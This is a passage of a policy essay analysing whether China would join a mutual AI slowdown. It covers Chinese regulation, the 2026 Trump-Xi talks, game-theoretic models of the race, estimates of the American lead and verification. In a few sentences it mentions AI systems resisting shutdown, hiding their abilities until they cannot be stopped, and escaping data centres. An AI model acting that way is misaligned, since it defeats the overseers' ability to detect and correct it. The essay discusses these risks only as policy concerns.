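The content rules show how much power the state already has over the labs. The internet regulator published its standards for generative AI in March 2025, and China Media Project says they had been in preparation since at least February 2024. The regulator already makes companies test their models for forbidden content before launch. It could use the same process to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or resists being shut down, and block its launch until it passed.

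Labs pay close attention to what the regulator wants. Lee says a Chinese developer's most immediate constraint is usually the fear of breaking a rule, especially one about politically sensitive content, since this could jeopardize the company's future business. Long-term catastrophic risk is hard to prioritize by comparison. So when a lab publishes nothing about catastrophic risk, Americans can reasonably infer that the state has not made it publish. But labs also follow content rules they did not choose, so their silence on catastrophic risk doesn't show what the state would demand if it changed its mind.

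However, the filing system controls only the public launch of a model, so a lab could keep training a more capable one and using it internally while it waited for approval. Anthropic's pause on general releases had the same limitation. To slow development, the state would have to supervise training or the supply of chips. In July, Xi called for new AI laws, systems to monitor risks and emergency procedures, and Thorbecke reports that officials have since announced plans for legislation on the "full life cycle" of AI. That phrase suggests the legislation could cover training too, but it is only planned and still far from an enforced limit.

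Many people in Beijing seem to think the state could deal with a dangerous AI system if one emerged. Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Lily Kuo of the New York Times writes that the official response to a rogue AI could be as simple as pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible (The Straits Times, 2026, *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls*).

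This confidence helps explain why officials can take the risk seriously without wanting to slow down, but it is probably excessive. A blackout in China would not stop copies of an open-weight model running in other countries, and a system able to hide its abilities might go undetected until officials could no longer stop it. If Chinese leaders came to doubt that they could shut such systems down, they would have a stronger reason to want limits in advance.

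### The talks with the United States

The two governments began discussing AI risks before the September argument. They agreed to cooperate on AI "guardrails" when Trump visited China in May 2026, and Wang counts this agreement among the trip's few concrete results. Later that month, Concordia AI described Chinese experts as cautiously optimistic about the new dialogue.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a channel for handling AI incidents and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House also announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet by November. It called this the "Super Intelligence" Dialogue because, it said, Trump and Xi had agreed to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

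Neither side agreed to slow anything down. Lee quotes Trump writing about AI before the talks: "I want to leave it exactly where it is". Trump added that this was China's position too. If he described it accurately, this is the most direct evidence that Beijing opposes even a mutual slowdown. But he was reporting the view of a government he was about to negotiate with, and the view he reported matched his own.

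An incident channel does not affect the pace of AI development, because governments use it only after something has gone wrong. It could still make a later limit easier to agree on. Using it honestly would require each government to disclose accidents it would rather hide, and each would learn something about whether the other reports truthfully.

Xi and Trump met again on 19 November, in Shenzhen. In the account by Xinhua, China's state news agency, only one sentence of Xi's remarks is about AI. He said the countries should coordinate to guard against its security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Xinhua also reported that Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation.

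Afterwards Trump said he and Xi would have "joint guardrails", without giving details. Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed on one principle, that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Thorbecke, who had hoped for more, called this "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". The principle also concerns how armies use AI, which is a separate issue from whether companies can keep control of it.

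In Shenzhen, the American president resisted rules, as reported in Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi had little to lose by asking for cooperation in general terms, particularly if he expected Trump to refuse anything strict. But an American who says that Beijing is the only obstacle to joint limits has to explain why Trump objected to regulation.

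### Three ways to refuse

The evidence for the three meanings of "China won't slow down" is very uneven.

| Claim | Evidence from 2026 | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| China would not slow down alone | Chen Yixin, Gao Wen and the *Qiushi* website all want development to continue | Strongly |
| China would reject an American plan | The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei; state media's charge of containment | Strongly, at least for a plan that keeps chip controls and an American lead |
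| China would refuse a limit that bound both countries and that each could check | Gao's and Gong's general objections, and Trump's description of China's position; against it, Xi's and Tang's calls for cooperation | Weakly |

The race argument needs the third claim, but a government that would accept a fair mutual limit would also refuse to slow down alone, as the American government does. Such a government would probably reject Amodei's plan too, because of the chip controls. These refusals are about as likely whether or not China would accept a mutual limit, so they should hardly change anyone's mind about whether it would.

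Gao's and Gong's remarks are more relevant because they objected to slowing down, not only to American terms. Their arguments would apply just as well to a treaty between equals. By contrast, Thorbecke reports that Wang Ruomeng of China's planning ministry told an audience that AI safety is "not a problem one company, industry or country can tackle alone". The remark is notable because Lee counts that ministry among those that favor speed. But Wang, like Xi and Tang, endorsed cooperation without endorsing a limit on development. A mutual slowdown would clearly be hard to get from Beijing, but these statements don't show that it would be impossible.

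China has also changed its policy on other global risks. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers came to see climate change as real and serious in the late 2000s, and that they will act on AI safety only if they likewise see it as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand. The comparison is somewhat encouraging, but China could cut emissions while selling the world solar panels and electric cars, and slowing AI would not create a similar industry.

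The simplest way to find out whether China would accept a mutual limit is to offer one. Neither Lee's account of the September summit nor Thorbecke's of the Shenzhen meeting mentions an American offer, and Trump had said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI where it was. As far as these accounts show, Xi has not yet had to accept or reject one.

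## If Chinese labs are careless, must the United States keep racing?

Even if Chinese labs are silent because they do no serious work on catastrophic risk and their leaders don't believe in it, it doesn't follow that the United States must keep racing. The case for racing depends on what the United States would gain by racing and lose by slowing down, and the labs' silence isn't evidence of either.

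### Two games

In the two games below, each country chooses to slow down or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the United States, and China's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. The games differ only in how much a country gets by racing while the other slows down.

| The United States | China | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
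| Slows | Slows | 4 | 4 |
| Slows | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Slows | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China slows, the United States gets 5 by racing and 4 by slowing. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing. It does better by racing either way, so even an American certain that China would slow should race. Evidence about China's intentions, including its labs' silence, therefore can't change the decision.

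In the assurance game, a country that races alone gets only 3, so each country would rather slow down if the other does. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, because two hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a rabbit alone. Boris Babic and Brian Wong write in Fortune (2026) that global competition in AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race.

Intentions do matter in the assurance game. If p is the probability that China slows, slowing is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Slowing is therefore better when p is greater than two thirds.

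Even then, silence changes the decision only if it moves someone across that threshold. An American who lowered their estimate of the chance that China would slow from 75% to 60% because of the silence should switch from slowing to racing. But in the earlier example of five silent labs, the estimate fell only from 20% to about 16%, so someone with that estimate should race with or without the silence.

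Citing Chinese labs' silence on safety fits poorly with calling the race a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the United States should race even if China would slow, so the case for racing doesn't depend on predicting that China won't. Anyone who needs that prediction has assumed an assurance game, perhaps without noticing, in which each side should slow if it is confident the other will. They should also accept that better evidence about China could make slowing the right choice.

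### How loss of control changes the game

A country gains less from racing when the other does not if the winner may lose control of what it builds. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, shows this with a simple model. Two countries each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or to hurry and take less care over safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If only one hurries, the careful one still has a probability x, less than half, of coming first. If either hurries, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, misuse and war.

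A country that hurries alone expects to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B), before subtracting the cost, c. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is less.

For example, suppose that coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2, and a careful country has a 25% chance of beating one that hurries. Hurrying alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 75%, a gain of 2 because coming first is worth 8 more than coming second. If the shared loss is 1, hurrying is worth it and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 3, they are in an assurance game, and the threshold for slowing happens to be two thirds again.

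The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers how likely a catastrophe must be for the race to stop being a prisoner's dilemma. The threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more. Unless they value winning very highly, they should not think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma.

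Some leaders might value winning that highly. One reader of the essay noted that superintelligence could let an individual live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Other leaders think the danger is imaginary, as Trump said in September, and for them the race could easily be a prisoner's dilemma.

The two countries could therefore be playing different games, although Abraham and colleagues assume that both see the same risks and rewards. That would help the argument from silence. If Chinese leaders saw no danger, they might race whatever the United States did, and an American government that feared loss of control would then do better to race too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. But this argument requires that the people who decide Chinese policy don't believe in the danger, and several of them have publicly warned about loss of control.

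Careless Chinese labs would also change the payoffs, though not always in favour of racing. The table keeps the assurance game's payoffs for slowing together (4) and racing alone (3) and varies the other two.

| Assumption | Slowing alone | Both racing | Slowing pays if China is more likely to slow than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Losing the race would be ruinous | −10 | 2 | 92% |
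| Losing would be only a setback | 1.5 | 2 | 33% |
| Racing would seldom prevent a disaster | 0 | 0.5 | 33% |

If a careless Chinese lab might build an uncontrollable system, many Americans would want an American lab to build advanced AI first. That helps only if the American lab could then protect everyone else. If a race makes disaster likely whoever wins, racing a careless rival is little better than letting that rival go ahead, as in the last row.

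Fear of losing control doesn't guarantee restraint, however. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with its own survival would build the superintelligence. It would hold back only if China were more than 90% likely to do the same.

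### Would superintelligence be decisive?

The second row of the table describes what Bessent seems to fear when he says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. The usual term is a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead so great that no rival could resist the country holding it.

Matt Sheehan told Thompson that "the prisoner's dilemma dynamic is real" but that he doubts superintelligence would let China destroy America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. He said that people who work on nuclear security find this very hard to believe. If he is right, slowing down alone would be less disastrous for a country, and racing alone would gain it less. Countries might still face a milder prisoner's dilemma over money and military advantage, but losing that competition would not be the end of the United States.

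The political scientist James Fearon similarly argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence, and others think espionage would make any lead short-lived. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report these views in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but are less confident themselves. They write that speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. They also point out that even an unjustified fear of a first strike can make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

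Other sceptics doubt that having the best model decides the outcome. Sebastian Mallaby, on a Council on Foreign Relations podcast (2026), said the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. The blogger Scott Alexander asks in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* who "won" the race for electricity. He points out that Edison got rich but his descendants don't rule the world, and that every developed country has electricity. This comparison works only if AI turns out to be an ordinary transformative technology, which people who fear a decisive advantage deny.

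Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give the country that built it a decisive advantage, and they argue that this is a reason not to race. The advantage would be decisive only if the superintelligence improved too fast for rivals to catch up, and developers would be most likely to lose control during such rapid improvement. If China believed that an American superintelligence would leave it defenceless, it would also have reason to attack American data centres before the United States finished building it. So the more strongly an American government believes that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, the more dangerous it should think the race is.

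This is a good reply to people who argue both that the race is safe and that winning it would bring a decisive advantage. But it doesn't settle which game the countries are playing, because a decisive advantage makes winning more valuable as well as more dangerous. A government confident that it could control a fast-improving system might still think racing was worth the risk.

### How long is the American lead?

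Americans also disagree about how much time the United States could safely lose. The gap with China looks different depending on whether people compare computing power, benchmark scores or particular abilities.

Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reports that some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. The lead then shrank to months, and "seemingly" to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the South China Morning Post, as the article says. But according to Uren (2026), in *Chipping Away at Chinese AI Risks*, American and British government testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 that July and found it about level with American frontier models from six months earlier.

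| Date | Source | Estimate of the American lead |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Alexander | Ten times as much computing power, worth about one to two years |
| May 2026 | CAISI | About eight months over DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | At least several months |
| July 2026 | Chow | Weeks rather than months |
| July 2026 | American and British testers, reported by Uren | About six months over Kimi K3 |
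| November 2026 | Amodei | Rarely more than 6 to 12 months |

Six to eight months seems the best estimate of the American lead in mid-2026, because it comes from governments that tested the models themselves. Public releases may understate the lead, since American companies have powerful models they haven't released. They may also overstate it in cybersecurity, where the House committees warned that the United States could no longer assume a six-month lead.

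Export controls on chips could keep the US lead from disappearing. Uren quotes two journalists who toured Chinese labs in May and heard practically every researcher complain that their company lacked the computing power to train and run models. He thinks the controls are imperfect "but they're biting".

### What safety would cost

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025), Alexander estimates how safety rules would affect America's lead. He considers laws that would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help with mass-casualty attacks, and report dangerous results. He puts the cost of the tests at perhaps $25 million, about a thousandth of the $25 billion to $75 billion needed to train a model like GPT-6. People at AI labs told him that complexity, staff and delay would bring the cost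 to about 1%. He allows another 1% for the next round of rules, such as outside audits and chip tracking.

If American companies have ten times as much computing power as Chinese ones and safety rules raise the cost of training by 2%, the American advantage falls to about 9.8 times. Alexander equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years, and at that rate the rules would shorten the lead by three to six days. Even if they raised training costs by 20%, the lead would shrink by only about one to two months.

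Alexander thinks chip exports affect the race far more than safety rules do. He cites an estimate that selling China better chips would cut the American advantage from 10 to 30 times to about two times. Yet some people who oppose safety rules because of China, such as David Sacks, have supported such sales. Alexander adds that safety rules could help the United States compete, because the security that stops an AI system from escaping a data centre also makes it harder for Chinese spies to break in.

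His estimates are rough, and most come from informal conversations. But they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for safety tests and system cards to erase the United States' lead. So even if Chinese labs never publish anything about safety, the United States can require both from its own companies and stay ahead.

The calculation does not cover a serious slowdown, which Alexander says most supporters want only if China joins. If American labs worked at half speed for a year while China kept its pace, they would lose six months of their lead, perhaps all of it. The loss might be smaller if Chinese labs are fast followers, because they would have less to copy. But nobody knows how much Chinese labs would slow down, and once they caught up, they could go ahead on their own.

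### Does a short lead favour a truce?

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that a short U.S. lead is a reason to cooperate, whereas the most common objection to slowing down treats it as a reason to keep racing. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might reasonably run if the rival starts at the beginning, but two runners who start together should agree to call off the race.

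Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that AI has no finish line and that a lead may compound. For example, a country whose AI is 5% better than its rival's might gain a 5% advantage, while one whose AI is 10% better might gain 20%. They reply that compounding gives the country already ahead the most reason to invest, while two countries that are level gain little from each step and can easily match each other.

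That reply is weaker if the American lead is six months. The United States is then neither level with China nor close to the finish, and its government might hope that the lead will compound. Goldstein and Salib themselves doubted that DeepSeek had caught up.

Goldstein and Salib's footrace can also be a prisoner's dilemma. Each runner might most like the other to stop while he runs on and collects the $50 million, so calling off the race works only if each can see that the other has stopped. They therefore propose a joint American and Chinese frontier lab, with shared profits and control, and ways for each country to check that the other isn't secretly running a better one. They cite New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear forces, but admit that its inspections broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

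*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026) is less trusting than its writers' earlier work. It argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China to get a mutual deal. Such a threat could make refusing a deal less attractive to Beijing, even if Chinese labs cared nothing about safety. But it could also convince Beijing that the United States wants to hold China back whatever China does.

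### Open models and enforcement

A slowdown at the frontier wouldn't recall the open models that Chinese labs have already released. If these models are about six months behind, anyone could soon have the hacking abilities of today's best American systems, and American companies may want still better models to defend themselves. This is a good argument for continuing defensive work but a weaker one for racing, because a faster frontier also gives followers more capable models to copy.

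Uren expects Beijing to restrict the most capable open models eventually, because criminals will use them for attacks that embarrass the Communist Party. He thinks Washington could encourage such rules now and help shape them. If he is right, the two governments could agree on restrictions without China adopting American ideas about catastrophic risk.

The objection that nobody could enforce an agreement is more serious, though how serious depends partly on which game the two countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by cheating undetected even if it expects the other to comply, whereas in an assurance game it has no reason to cheat unless it fears the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect, because it only has to make each government confident enough to cooperate. They also think a superintelligence project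 would need data centres too large to hide.

Katzke and Futerman draw on research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating often reveal military secrets too. The problem is worst for technologies with both civilian and military uses, and Katzke and Futerman concede that arms control for AI in general would probably fail. They have more hope for a ban only on superintelligence projects, which they expect to look different from civilian work.

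That expectation looks doubtful when commercial labs are building the most capable models and using them to develop their successors. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't show whether its computers are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Checking that a lab has slowed its work would be harder still. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, would also make cheating easier to hide.

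### How each country could prove the other right

In an assurance game, one side's mistaken belief that the other will race can cause the other to race. Suppose each government would slow down if it were more than two thirds confident that the other would too, and each starts out 70% confident. American officials take Chinese labs' silence on safety as a bad sign, lower their estimate to 64%, and decide to race. Chinese officials see this and race too. The Americans then appear to have been right about China, even though China would have slowed down if the United States had.

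Some Chinese and American readings of each other look alike. An article in China-US Focus says American policy went from "hitting the brakes" under Biden to "stepping on the gas" under Trump, who it says put national interests first at the potential expense of China and others. A Chinese official who took this as proof that the United States would never slow down would be drawing much the same inference that Americans draw from the behavior of China's labs.

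Even an offer to cooperate can look like a trap. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, Mark Beall recounts reminding a counterpart in Beijing that after the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow spent more than ten years working towards cooperation on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well" for the Soviets.

In an essay quoted by Thompson, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab writes that Chinese researchers tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly, through robots and experience of the physical world, while Americans are more likely to expect it to arrive suddenly, through software. She attributes the difference partly to China's strength in robotics and America's in chips. Each country may therefore also misjudge what the other is building, because it looks for its own kind of race.

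Political scientists call a more general version of this problem the security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to protect itself threaten another, which then arms in response. Countries can also badly misjudge their rivals. In the late 1950s, for example, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead, but both countries still went on to build large new missile forces. Misjudgment was only one cause of that build-up, since the two countries also had real conflicts.

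Evidence specific to AI comes mostly from games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024) drew on exercises in which people played the roles of governments and companies. They concluded in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* that powerful actors are inevitably tempted to see AI as a race and to neglect the dangers they share.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used another game, in which players gained more from unsafe development in every round, but the risk of disaster built up. Once that risk could exceed about 13%, two players who were always safe would do better overall than two who were always unsafe. The paper found that players took the unsafe option because they were falling behind. If labs behave the same way, some of the carelessness Americans see in China may be a response to the American lead. But players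 in a game don't answer to investors or a Politburo, so the experiment shows only that this is possible.

American restraint might not end the race either. Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they want the United States to avoid provoking it. But Chinese labs also compete with one another for customers, and DeepSeek's founder seems devoted to AGI for its own sake. The labs might keep racing even if Washington did everything it could to reassure Beijing.

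Misplaced trust can also do great harm. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. In the assurance game, a country that slows alone gets a payoff of 0 when it could have had 2 by racing. If a decisive advantage is possible, the loss could be far worse and permanent.

Governments can limit that loss by taking small steps and checking each other after every one. If the United States slowed for a month and found that China had not, it would lose at most about a month of its lead. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, repeated choices like this can sustain cooperation even when a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a country that cheats now can expect its rival to race later. But the game ends when somebody builds AGI, and the threat of later punishment then deters nobody. Cooperation is therefore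 easier to sustain while AGI is unlikely to arrive before the next check, and a government that expects AGI within weeks would have much less reason to risk slowing down.
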